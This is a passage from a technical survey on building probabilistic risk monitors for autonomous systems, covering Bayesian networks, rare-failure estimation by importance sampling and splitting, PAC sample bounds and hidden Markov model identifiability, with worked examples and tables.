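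Other projects combine data and expertise. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) takes the edges from experts, because there are too few recorded interactions to learn them reliably, and estimates the probability tables from data. In *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025) built a network by hand for a car that must react when another vehicle cuts in. They fitted only the curve that predicts lane changes, using data from one pair of speeds, 100 and 60 km/h. In simulated high-speed scenarios, 9.22% of runs ended in a crash, compared with 25.30% for the driver model they extended. At low speeds the figure was 6.81%, slightly worse than for two rule-based models. These crash rates do not measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

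SINADRA, a framework that Reich and Trapp introduced for cars, can use either source. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, implemented it with a network that predicts what another driver intends to do. The program converts the prediction into possible trajectories and then into a risk, such as the risk from the vehicle ahead braking. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) refers to a method for building SINADRA's networks with machine learning, and to lane-change predictions based on a dataset of motorway traffic.

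*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a network for automated valet parking built mostly from expert knowledge. The edges come from a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to cause an accident. Experts fill in most of the initial probability tables, which engineers can later refine with data. During use, the monitor enters conditions such as rain and poor light into the network and computes a confidence score for the car's object detector. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) designed a network by hand for vehicles in a convoy. One variable records whether a camera image differs too much from the traffic-sign classifier's training data. If it does, the network gives more weight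 to a fallback mode, even when speed and distance look safe.

*SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) presents a drone monitor with a similar purpose, but it combines a fault tree with Markov models and preset failure rates instead of using a Bayesian network. In the paper's test, the monitor recommends an emergency landing when the estimated probability of failure exceeds 0.9. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates risk from bow-tie diagrams, which connect the causes of a hazard to its consequences.

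### How a missing edge or a thin table hides danger

The drone network has no edge from headwind to failure, so it models wind as affecting failure only through the battery. Suppose the 39 failures were distributed as follows.

| Headwind | Battery | Missions | Failures | Observed risk | Network's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | low | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| yes | healthy | 140 | 6 | 0.043 | 0.01 |
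| no | low | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| no | healthy | 760 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

For missions with a headwind and a healthy battery, the network reports less than a quarter of the observed risk. The edge would add two parameters, so it would have to raise L by 6.9 to be accepted under BIC. It raises L by only 6.0, so BIC rejects it. Yet if wind made no difference to missions with a healthy battery, the chance of six or more of their nine failures falling in those 140 missions would be less than one in a thousand. The network still passes the averaged test of conservatism, because it reports a risk of 0.01 for all 900 missions with a healthy battery and nine of them fail. Engineers who know that wind can blow the drone off course should add the edge themselves, whatever its score.

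The same penalty explains why Jaeger and colleagues found so few edges. In their largest system, 22 edges can connect at most 44 of the 420 properties. For at least 376 properties, the network therefore gives the same probability whatever the monitor observes about the others. They explain that most of the dependences are very weak and that BIC treats them as independence. But each property has five possible values, so a single edge adds at least 16 parameters. With 5,000 runs, the edge must raise L by at least 68 to offset the penalty, and a dependence that matters only in a few dangerous runs is unlikely to do that. The small number of edges also keeps query times short. As the number of runs grows without limit, hill climbing finds a network that can represent the true distribution, but this is not guaranteed with 5,000 runs.

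Experts can leave out a dependence too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate the probability that several events occur together by multiplying their separate probabilities. Suppose a car's camera and laser scanner each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.0001 that both miss. But if fog is present 2% of the time and all the misses happen in fog, each sensor misses half the pedestrians in fog. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, both miss with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is 50 times higher. A network with edges from fog to both sensors would give the correct figure.

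Adding edges creates a different problem, because each yes/no parent doubles the number of rows in a table. With ten such parents, the table for mission failure has 1,024 rows, more than the number of recorded missions. Suppose the drone lost its satellite signal in 20 missions and also had a low battery in two of them. Even if the true risk of failure with both problems were 0.6, there would be about a one in six chance that those two missions both succeeded, and the fitted risk would then be zero.

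Some combinations never occur in the recordings, so the engineers have no frequency to enter for them. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro use a uniform prior, which works like smoothing in a Markov chain. For a yes/no failure variable, a row with no data then has a risk of 0.5. That is probably too high for most combinations, but much safer than a default of zero.

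## Learning about failures that almost never appear in the data

A fitted model is most likely to mislead where failures are rarest, because it estimates their probability from few events or none. If the robot's unseen step from C to X had a true probability of 0.002, there would still be about a 13.5% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no collision in 1,000 independent steps from C.

### What a count of zero rules out

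A count of zero still limits how large the true probability can plausibly be. If each step ends in a collision with probability p, then n independent steps pass without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the step from C to X, this gives the earlier limit of 0.003. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials. Carter and Woolson calculate that if seven patients take a drug and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

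If the event occurred a few times, engineers can solve the corresponding equation for the binomial distribution. For the robot's 200 steps from N, the probability of two or fewer collisions falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.031, which is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on p.

These bounds can change a monitor's output considerably. When 0.003 replaces the zero, the two-step risk from C rises from 0.001 to 0.0067.

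Both bounds assume independent steps. If direct collisions from C happen only under conditions that last a whole episode, such as a wet floor, the relevant count is 52 episodes without one, and the bound is 5.6% of episodes. The count also depends on which collisions the robot can record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the 3/n rule to medical reviewers, advises them to check how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. If a robot logs only hard impacts, scrapes against the shelves will be missing from the data, however often they happen.

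Engineers can rule out a transition entirely only if they assume something about the system. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents monitors for unknown Markov chains in which the probability of every possible transition is at least a known minimum. If that minimum were 0.01, a possible step from C to X would go unseen in 1,000 attempts with a probability of at most 0.004%, so the engineers could treat an unseen step as impossible. If the minimum were 0.001, that probability could be as high as 37%, too high to rule the step out. Skurka and colleagues instead assume that they know which transitions exist, for example from the laws of motion.

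As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains, the number of ordinary simulation runs needed to estimate a failure probability p grows in proportion to 1/p. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p runs, which is 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. Engineers change the simulator's probabilities so that failures become common, then give each trace u a weight that corrects for the change. The weight is the likelihood ratio:

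w(u) = P(u in the original simulator) / P(u in the changed simulator).

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing traces, divided by the number of all traces.

Suppose a simulated robot moves from N to X with probability 0.01, and the engineers raise this to 0.20. The other steps from N then have a total probability of 0.80 instead of 0.99. A collision gets a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and any other step gets 0.99/0.80 = 1.2375. If 100 sampled steps contain 20 collisions, the weighted counts are

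20 × 0.05 = 1 collision and 80 × 1.2375 = 99 other steps,

which gives back the original probability of 0.01. The standard error is 0.002. Ordinary sampling would need about 2,475 steps to match it.

This example is circular, because the engineers had to know the 0.01 to compute the weights. The method is useful for long runs, where they know the probability of each step but not the probability that the steps combine into a failure. The weight of a whole trace is the product of the ratios for its steps.

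### Learning a monitor from weighted traces

*Accelerated Learning of Predictive Runtime Monitors for Rare Failure* (Babaee, Ganesh and Sedwards, 2019) uses importance sampling to learn a Markov chain. The method replaces Alergia's prefix tree with a weighted prefix tree, in which each trace adds its likelihood ratio to a node's count instead of adding 1. A chapter of Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee's thesis describes the method in detail.

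For the die simulated by coin flips, the thesis makes a six more likely by raising the probability of each of the three flips that lead to it from 0.5 to 0.9. Of 1,000 simulated traces, 252 end in a six. Each of these has a weight of (0.5/0.9)³ = 0.17, so together they count as only 43 traces.

The method can also combine ordinary and changed simulations. Each group of traces receives a share of the total weight equal to its true probability. If 0.17% of runs fail, 500 failing traces get a total weight of 1.7 and 500 successful ones get 998.3. To set these shares, engineers need an estimate of the overall failure probability, which according to the thesis typically comes from a separate rare-event simulation. If that estimate is too low, the monitor's risk estimates will tend to be too low too.

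Small weights may also cause trouble when the algorithm merges nodes. The thesis uses the weighted counts in the Hoeffding test, which accepts merges more readily as counts fall. A node that only failing traces reach would have a weight of at most 1.7, however many of the 500 traces pass through it. With α = 0.05, the test would accept any merge between two such nodes. The thesis notes that the engineers can multiply all the weights by a common factor, and that this may affect which nodes merge.

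The case study is the bounded retransmission protocol, which sends a file in 64 chunks and resends each chunk at most twice. In the rare failure, the sender never reports a successful transmission. The thesis gives the probability of this failure as 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, but this seems to be a misprint for 1.7 × 10⁻³, because a set of 10,000 ordinary traces chosen to match the true probability contained 17 failures.

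The experiment compared 1,000 models, each learned from 10,000 ordinary traces, with one importance-sampled model learned from 1,000 traces, of which 500 were failures from a changed simulator. The ordinary training sets contained between 6 and 34 failures. A set with six failures gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0006, about a third of the true value, and engineers who had collected only that set would have had no way to tell that the estimate was too low. The importance-sampled model's predictions from the start of a transmission nearly matched the true probabilities at horizons of up to 1,000 steps. The thesis attributes a small gap at around 400 steps to a state abstraction that keeps only two of the system's variables.

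A monitor needs accurate risk estimates in every state, not only at the start. The thesis therefore compared the distribution of predicted risks across each model's states with that of the true risks, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Training data | Traces | Failures among them | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
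| Ordinary simulation | 10,000 | 17 | 0.63 |
| Importance sampling | 1,000 | 500 | 0.19 |

The importance-sampled model did much better with a tenth of the data, even though the ordinary training set chosen for the thesis was a favourable one. Babaee, Ganesh and Sedwards write of "orders of magnitude fewer samples", which is fair if the aim is to see many failures, since 500 failures would take about 300,000 ordinary traces. But a statistic of 0.19 still means that, at some level of risk, the share of states below that level was off by 19 percentage points. The statistic also doesn't depend on which state has which risk. A model that swapped the risks of a safe state and a dangerous one would still score zero, the best possible score, so the result cannot show whether the monitor is conservative.

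### When the changed simulator misses a failure

Importance sampling requires a simulator whose probabilities engineers can change, and they must be able to compute the likelihood ratios. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee notes that this is much harder when the traces come from executions of the real system. Engineers could loosen a robot's brakes to see more collisions, but they couldn't calculate how much this changed the probability of each recorded run.

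The estimate also describes the simulator, not the robot. If the original simulator gives the step from C to X a probability of zero, every trace containing that step has a weight of zero, however often the changed simulator produces it.

The choice of changes also matters. Suppose a robot fails in one run in 1,000, half the time because of its brakes and half because of a sensor. The engineers raise the probability of a brake failure from 0.0005 to 0.2, but their changes accidentally lower the probability of a sensor failure from 0.0005 to 0.00005. In 1,000 simulated runs, they would see about 200 brake failures and have a 95% chance of seeing no sensor failure. In that case, they would estimate the risk at about 0.0005, half its true value, with an apparent standard error of only 6%. In most of the remaining cases, a single sensor failure with a weight of 10 would push the estimate up to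 about 0.0105, so the estimates are right on average even though nearly all of them are too low.

He, Ding and colleagues (2020) warn that importance sampling can produce this kind of undetected underestimate when engineers apply it to learned systems they cannot inspect, and propose a way to design samplers with statistical guarantees. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where even a one-in-a-billion failure matters if more than a billion people run agents continuously. Reijsbergen's thesis on importance sampling for system failures notes that an unsuitable sampling distribution can make the variance of the estimate infinite.

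### Splitting and stress testing

Splitting makes failures easier to reach without changing any probabilities. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, start with 250 simulated drives and measure how close each comes to breaking a traffic rule. They discard the 25 safest and replace them with copies of the others. Each copy follows its original until the original first comes closer to a violation than the discarded drives did, then continues with fresh random noise. They repeat this, keeping 90% of the drives each round, so a violation that takes 66 rounds to reach has a probability of about 0.9⁶⁶, or 0.001.

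They tested the method on a lane change in which errors in the car's perception were the only source of randomness. The first column of results comes from 100,000 ordinary simulations and is treated as the true value. The other columns are averages over five repetitions.

| Rule | True value | Ordinary, 250 runs | Importance sampling, fixed changes | Importance sampling, learned changes | Splitting |
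|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 0.0015 |
| Keep traffic flowing | 0.0036 | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0047 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

Both versions of importance sampling understated the risk by a factor of more than 1,000 on every rule. The fixed version made the car miss half of all obstacles, and the weights became extreme over a 40-step drive. If the real detector missed 5% of obstacles, a drive with 20 misses and 20 detections would have a weight of 0.1²⁰ × 1.9²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The learned version used cross-entropy minimisation, which Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee suggests for choosing the changes. For the rule on traffic flow, its simulations produced more and more violations while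 the estimated probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suspect it had learned to produce a small set of unlikely violations.

Splitting came close on the first three rules, although it understated the risk of unnecessary braking by a quarter. For the rarest violation, its average estimate was seven times too high, and the results varied widely between repetitions. The method was sensitive to the number of drives discarded per round. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) likewise reports that efficiency depends strongly on the levels at which the simulation splits. Splitting also needs failures that develop through intermediate stages, so it would help little with a robot that jumps straight from C to X.

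Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without estimating their overall probability. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) train a reinforcement learning program in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The program receives more reward for more likely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable path to a failure. They used this method to find near mid-air collisions in prototypes of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.

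*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary runs in which another vehicle cut in, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.0015 on the probability of a collision per run. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs, but the collisions tended to follow one pattern. A second method, which trains a diffusion model to generate dangerous sensor noise, produced collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but these were more varied and more likely to occur in practice.

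Both methods choose the noise to cause accidents, so neither percentage is the truck's accident rate. The runs are more useful for checking the model's structure. A single simulated collision directly from C would show the robot's engineers that the transition marked zero in their table can happen, at least in the simulator, and that they need to estimate its probability. They could then run more simulations of that transition, much as Skurka and colleagues direct sampling to where their monitor's risk is most uncertain.

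## How many runs a guarantee needs

The risk that the monitor reports combines many transition probabilities, so a confidence limit on one of them does not limit the error in the risk. Engineers need a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound on the risk itself, which guarantees that the estimate lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample.

### Estimating a single probability

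Suppose engineers want to know only the probability p that a run ends in a violation. They record n independent runs and compute the share with a violation, p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 3.69/0.02, or 185 runs. For ε = 0.001 it is about 1.84 million, because an error 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many runs.

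The bound is two-sided, so the estimate may still be too low by up to ε. To be conservative, the monitor must report p̂ + ε. Only underestimates matter then, so ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ), and 150 runs are enough for ε = 0.1. Even so, one sample in twenty may produce a monitor that understates the risk.

An ε of 0.1 is far too large for the robot, whose estimated three-step risk from N was 0.0137. The true risk could be anywhere from zero to 0.1137, so a conservative monitor would have to report 0.1137, more than eight times the estimate. It would also report at least 0.1 in every other state, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.05 would sound constantly.

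The formula asks for more runs than rare events require, because it has to hold even for p = 1/2, where samples vary most. After 185 runs without a violation, the 3/n rule already gives an upper limit of 0.016. Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, use a stopping rule that takes the estimate into account:

n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) × [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2ε/3)²].

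For p̂ = 0.0137 and ε = 0.001, this bound requires about 104,000 runs instead of 1.84 million. In tests with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, a bound of this type cut the number of runs from 38,000 to 506 for some requirements. One of the tested systems had 10 billion states, but the number of runs needed to estimate a single probability does not depend on the size of the system.

### How small transition errors grow

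Suppose a driving monitor records ten steps per second. At each step, a car in the state "Following" stays there with probability 0.999, collides with probability 0.0005 and stops safely with probability 0.0005. Collision and a safe stop are equally likely, so the car eventually collides with probability 0.5. If the fitted chain instead has probability 0.0001 for a collision and 0.0009 for a safe stop, no entry is off by more than 0.0004, but the fitted risk is only 0.1. The small error matters because it recurs at each step, and the car stays in "Following" for 1,000 steps on average.

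A horizon limits this growth. If each state's fitted transition probabilities are within d of the true ones in total variation distance, each step of the backward calculation adds an error of at most d, so the error in the risk after h steps is at most h × d. With a horizon of ten seconds, or 100 steps, the car's error is at most 0.04. The true risk over those ten seconds is 0.048 and the fitted risk is 0.0095. The absolute error is now small, but the fitted risk is still only about a fifth of the true risk.

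### Guaranteeing one requirement

Bazille and colleagues show that simple frequency estimates are enough for a single requirement. They consider the probability that a system reaches a failure state before it returns to its starting state. In the fitted chain, this probability equals the share of recorded runs that failed, as it did in the robot's chain (2/52).

Counting visits shows why. In the recordings, the number of visits to a state is the number of runs that start there plus the number of recorded steps into it. The expected visits in the fitted chain satisfy the same equation, because the chain's probabilities are the recorded shares of steps. The expected number of arrivals at the failure state therefore equals the recorded average. Since each run can arrive there only once, the chain's failure probability equals the share of recorded runs that failed. So engineers can learn the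 whole chain from the same 185 runs they would need to estimate this one probability directly.

This guarantee covers the risk at the start of a run, but a monitor also reports the risk later, in states that few runs may have reached. If five of the 185 runs passed through a state with a true risk of 0.3, there is a 17% chance that none of them failed. The equality does not hold for a fixed horizon. If every run spent exactly two recorded moments in some state and then failed, the fitted chain would give a risk of 0.5 within one step of entering that state, although the true risk is zero.

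Engineers can avoid both problems by estimating each state's risk directly. For each state, they take the runs that visited it and compute the share that had a violation within the horizon after the first visit. To cover 16 states at once, they divide δ by 16, which raises the requirement from 185 to 324 runs through each state. Collecting that many runs through a rare state may take a very long time.

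### Guaranteeing a whole logic

Some engineers want a chain that they can use for requirements nobody has written yet. Computation tree logic (CTL) is a formal language for requirements about a system's possible futures. For the CTL properties that Bazille and colleagues consider, the probability always has the same form. It is the chance that the system reaches one set of states without first leaving another. They prove that

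|true probability − fitted probability| < ℓ × η / Cond.

Here η is the largest sum of absolute errors in any row of the transition table. Cond is the smallest probability, over all states where the outcome is still open, that the outcome is settled within ℓ steps.

The proof adds up the errors in blocks of ℓ steps. Each block adds an error of at most ℓη for the runs that reach it. The outcome of a run is settled within a block with probability at least Cond, so at most a fraction 1 − Cond of the runs continue unsettled into the next block. The total error is therefore at most ℓη × (1 + (1 − Cond) + (1 − Cond)² + …) = ℓη/Cond. For the car, η is 0.0008 and the outcome is settled within one step with probability 0.001, so the bound is 0.8, twice the actual error of 0.4.

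The conditioning number B is the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all sets of target states. For the car it is 1,000. To keep the error in the risk below ε, the error in each row must stay below ε/B, so the amount of data grows with the square of B. Each state i needs

n_i ≥ (1.1 × B)² × H

recorded visits, where H is the right-hand side of the stopping rule, with δ divided by the number of states that have more than one successor.

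The theorem also requires the fitted chain to have the same possible transitions as the real one. If the recordings contained no exit from "Following", a chain fitted by counting would never leave that state, and its collision risk from there would be zero. The researchers therefore assume that engineers know which transitions are possible, and they use Laplace smoothing to give each one a positive probability. They choose the added constant so that smoothing increases the permitted statistical error by at most a tenth, which explains the factor of 1.1. *ProbGuard* always adds one. In a state with 200 visits and four possible successors, an unseen transition then gets a probability of 0.0049, about twice the change that the formula allows at ε = 0.1.

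The table shows how many recorded steps the method needed in tests with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| System | States | Steps, one requirement | Steps, all of CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First small chain | 3 | 191 | 1,463 |
| Second small chain | 3 | 991 | 4,159 |
| Fully connected chain | 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| Nine components that fail and undergo repair | 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| Fully connected chain | 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

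For most systems, covering all of CTL took three to eight times as much data as covering one requirement. The exception is the system with nine components, which has a state where all nine have failed. Estimating the probability of reaching that state takes few steps, because runs that never reach it are enough to show that the probability is very low. But estimating what happens afterwards requires many visits to that state. A monitor that has to work in such an emergency needs the guarantee for all of CTL, at least for that state.

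The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times on each of the two small chains. The fitted probability of failure was within 0.1 of the true one 999 times on one chain and 995 times on the other, more than the 950 the guarantee required.

However, the derivation has a gap for chains with many successors per state. The stopping rule limits the error in each entry of a row, but the theorem holds only if the sum of those errors is limited. In the chain with 200 states, 79,823 steps give about 400 visits per state, divided among 200 equally likely successors. The errors in a typical row would then add up to about 0.5 instead of 0.1, and for some set of next states the combined probability would be wrong by about 0.25. The error would probably be much smaller for a requirement chosen before the engineers saw the data, but the guarantee is supposed to cover all requirements at once.

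### Why no sample covers every requirement

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run step by step, so its formulas can count events. Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee a given accuracy for all LTL formulas. Their proof adapts an argument about two coin-like systems from *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2016).

Suppose the real system outputs a or b with equal probability at each step, and the fitted chain outputs b with probability 0.51. A requirement that at most 50.5% of the first 40,000 symbols are b holds with probability 0.98 in the real system but only 0.02 in the fitted chain. More data would reduce the error of 0.01, but a formula that counts over a longer run can magnify any remaining error in the same way.

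Engineers can still learn a chain for one fixed requirement. Daca and colleagues also show that engineers can estimate the largest difference between two chains if they consider only requirements with automata up to a fixed size and know a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If they know that every transition probability has at most two decimal places, for example, they can recover the exact chain with high probability by rounding their estimates.

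### The figures for ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* applies these results with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Domain | Guarantee | Conditioning number | Runs required | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | All of CTL | 1 to 481 | 530 to about 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Driving | One requirement | 10⁷ to 10⁸ (not needed for this guarantee) | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

Household tasks move forward from one stage to the next, which keeps the conditioning number moderate, but a car stays in the same state for thousands of steps. With B = 10⁷, the factor (1.1 × B)² alone is 1.2 × 10¹⁴. At ten recorded steps per second, that many visits to a single state would take more than 380,000 years. The researchers therefore dropped the CTL guarantee for driving and used frequency estimates with the bound for one requirement.

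A fixed horizon would have helped because the outcome is always settled after h steps, so h can replace B. With a ten-second horizon, that value would fall from at least 10 million to 100. The factor would still be about 12,000, but engineers could collect that much data for the common states.

The upper figure for household tasks looks too low. With B = 481, the factor is about 280,000, and H is at least 46 at this accuracy. The formula therefore requires almost 13 million visits to every state with more than one successor, so each of 100,000 runs would have to visit each of those states about 130 times.

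With the 30 runs the researchers used, the formula for a single probability gives ε = 0.25. The 47% and 57% collision risks in the left-turn scenario differ by only 0.10. Even this weak guarantee covers only the risk at the start of a run. *ProbGuard* presents its experiments as a test of practical usefulness, not as certification.

### Limits that no learning method can beat

A cleverer method might need less data than these formulas suggest. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, show how much room there is for improvement. They consider a chain with d states that engineers observe in a single long run. To learn every row of the transition table to within ε, any method needs, in the worst case, a run whose length is at least a constant times the larger of

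d / (ε² × π*) and d × ln(d) / γ,

where π* is the share of time that the chain spends in its rarest state, and γ measures how quickly it forgets where it started. Simple counting with a minor correction for unvisited states comes close to this limit.

The first term comes from the rarest state. Learning a row with d entries takes about d/ε² visits to that row's state, and the chain visits the rarest state once every 1/π* steps on average. With ten states, ε = 0.1 and a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps, the term is 10 million. This is a problem for safety monitors because the rare states are often the dangerous ones. The result also assumes that the chain keeps returning to every state.

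Wolfer and Kontorovich contrast their measure of error with one by Hao and colleagues, which weights each state by how often the chain visits it. Bounds on this weighted error need not depend on π*, but the error can be low even when the learner's estimates for the rarest state are very poor. Such a bound may be enough for a monitor that has to be accurate on average, but not for one that must be conservative on every trace.

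*Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) extends this type of analysis to systems where someone chooses actions as the process runs. The number of samples needed also depends on how strongly the process mixes.

### Hidden Markov models

Engineers cannot count visits to an HMM's hidden states, and sometimes no amount of data will reveal the true model. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, call an HMM identifiable if no other permitted HMM produces the same distribution over observations. Some definitions treat models that differ only in the names of their hidden states as the same.

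Suppose a sensor reads "close" at 10% of moments, independently each time. In one model, a hazard is present at 10% of moments and always causes that reading. In another, a hazard is present at 20% of moments and causes the reading half the time. The recordings look identical under both models, but after the reading "far", the probability of a hazard is zero in the first and 11% in the second. If the second model is correct, engineers who fitted the first could not tell from the recordings that it underestimates the risk.

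This ambiguity matters when engineers assign a risk to a hidden state. If the safety requirement refers only to observable events, such as a collision signal, two models with the same distribution over observations always give the same risk. If it refers to hidden states, engineers need to know whether their model is identifiable. Zubia and Jansen prove that checking this is coNP-hard even for simply described families of models.

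Near the boundary of identifiability, the amount of data grows steeply. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, study HMMs with two hidden states. Let a be a lower bound on the probability of switching from either state to the other, b a measure of how strongly the present state depends on the previous one, and c the difference between the two states' observation probabilities. The parameters become learnable only when the number of observations exceeds a multiple of

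1 / (a² × b⁴ × c⁶).

If the difference between the sensor readings in the two states halves, the threshold rises 64-fold. If a fault becomes ten times less likely to start, so that a falls tenfold, the threshold rises 100-fold. Abraham and colleagues believe such conditions largely explain the poor results other researchers had seen with expectation–maximisation, the family of algorithms that includes Baum–Welch. They think the parameters were nearly unlearnable for any algorithm.

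With more than two states, it also matters how many of them look alike. Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models*, analyse models where each state produces readings scattered around its own centre. The data consist of many independent runs of fixed length, as in a set of recorded episodes. If the closest centres are a distance Δ apart and at most s centres lie close together, their bound on the error in the centres contains the factor

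1 / Δ^(2s − 2).

With Δ = 0.1, the factor is 100 for four states that form two separate pairs and 1,000,000 for four states in a single cluster. A model may therefore fit the observations almost perfectly even though its hidden states and transitions are quite wrong.

Adding hidden states as a precaution makes the guarantee weaker. Halving the bound on the error in the centres takes four times as many runs if the model has the correct number of states, but sixteen times as many if it has too many. In a model with too many states, several fitted states may represent the same real state, and the data may not determine their individual transition probabilities. Both rates assume that the engineers have found the global maximum of the likelihood, which Baum–Welch does not guarantee.

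Spectral algorithms avoid local maxima by working with the observed frequencies of short sequences. *Reduced-Rank Hidden Markov Models* (2009) gives a finite-sample bound for one such algorithm. The bound limits the error in the joint probabilities of observation sequences, which the algorithm estimates without recovering the hidden parameters. This suits requirements about observable events, but a monitor needs conditional probabilities, and dividing by the probability of a rare trace magnifies the error. Suppose a trace has probability 0.002 and leads to a violation half the time. A model that moved a probability of only 0.0005 from the violating continuations to the safe ones would report a risk of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

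Some guarantees are too weak to be of practical use. In the slides *PAC-Learning of HMM*, Gavaldà, Keller and colleagues examine an algorithm that learns probabilistic automata, which are related to hidden Markov models. Its formal bound requires more than 10²⁰ samples for an automaton with only three states and an accuracy of 0.1. They consider the analysis far from tight, so the algorithm may work with much less data, but engineers could not cite the bound as evidence that it had worked on a smaller sample.

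### Errors that remain with unlimited data

All these bounds assume that the fitted model has the right form and that the recorded runs come from the conditions in which the monitor will operate. If the states are wrong, or if the next step depends on earlier steps that the current state doesn't record, more runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number, as with the speeding robot.

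The risk from the start of a run is an exception. Its estimate is the share of runs that failed, which is accurate even if the system is not a Markov chain over the chosen states. Engineers could use it to check the whole model, but it can't replace the risk estimate for each state.

Even that estimate can become wrong if conditions change. Suppose 2% of the recorded runs were on a wet floor, where the collision risk is 0.4, and the rest were on a dry floor, where it is 0.006. The average risk is 0.014, and 1.84 million runs would determine it to within 0.001. If the share of wet floors later rises to 10%, the true average becomes 0.045, and the estimate is wrong by about 30 times the guaranteed margin.

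## Models built to overstate the risk

Engineers can make sure that any remaining error in a fitted model leads it to overstate the risk. They can give each transition a range of probabilities and report the highest risk that any model within those ranges allows. Or they can derive most of the model from the system's known dynamics, assume the worst outcome where several are possible, and fit only what they cannot derive, usually the errors in perception.

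The robot's upper confidence limits were 0.031 for the step from N to X and 0.003 for the step from C to X. Suppose the engineers use these limits as the probabilities and subtract the increases from the probabilities of the safest steps, so that the probability of going from N to C falls to 0.729 and that of staying in C falls to 0.897. The backward calculation then gives the following risks.

| Horizon | From N, fitted | From N, raised | From C, fitted | From C, raised |
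|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.0100 | 0.0310 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| 2 steps | 0.0124 | 0.0406 | 0.0010 | 0.0088 |
| 3 steps | 0.0137 | 0.0472 | 0.0021 | 0.0149 |

The three-step risk more than triples when the robot starts in N and rises sevenfold when it starts in C. With an alarm threshold of 0.03, the fitted model never triggers an alarm before a collision, while the raised model triggers one whenever the robot is in N, which is the case in one of every six recorded steps.

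### Finding the worst case inside the intervals

An interval model sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of every transition. The probabilities of leaving a state must add up to 1, so they cannot be chosen independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such models, gives a simple way to find the worst combination. To find the highest risk, the method first gives each possible next state its lower limit. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each state up to its upper limit before moving on to the next most dangerous.

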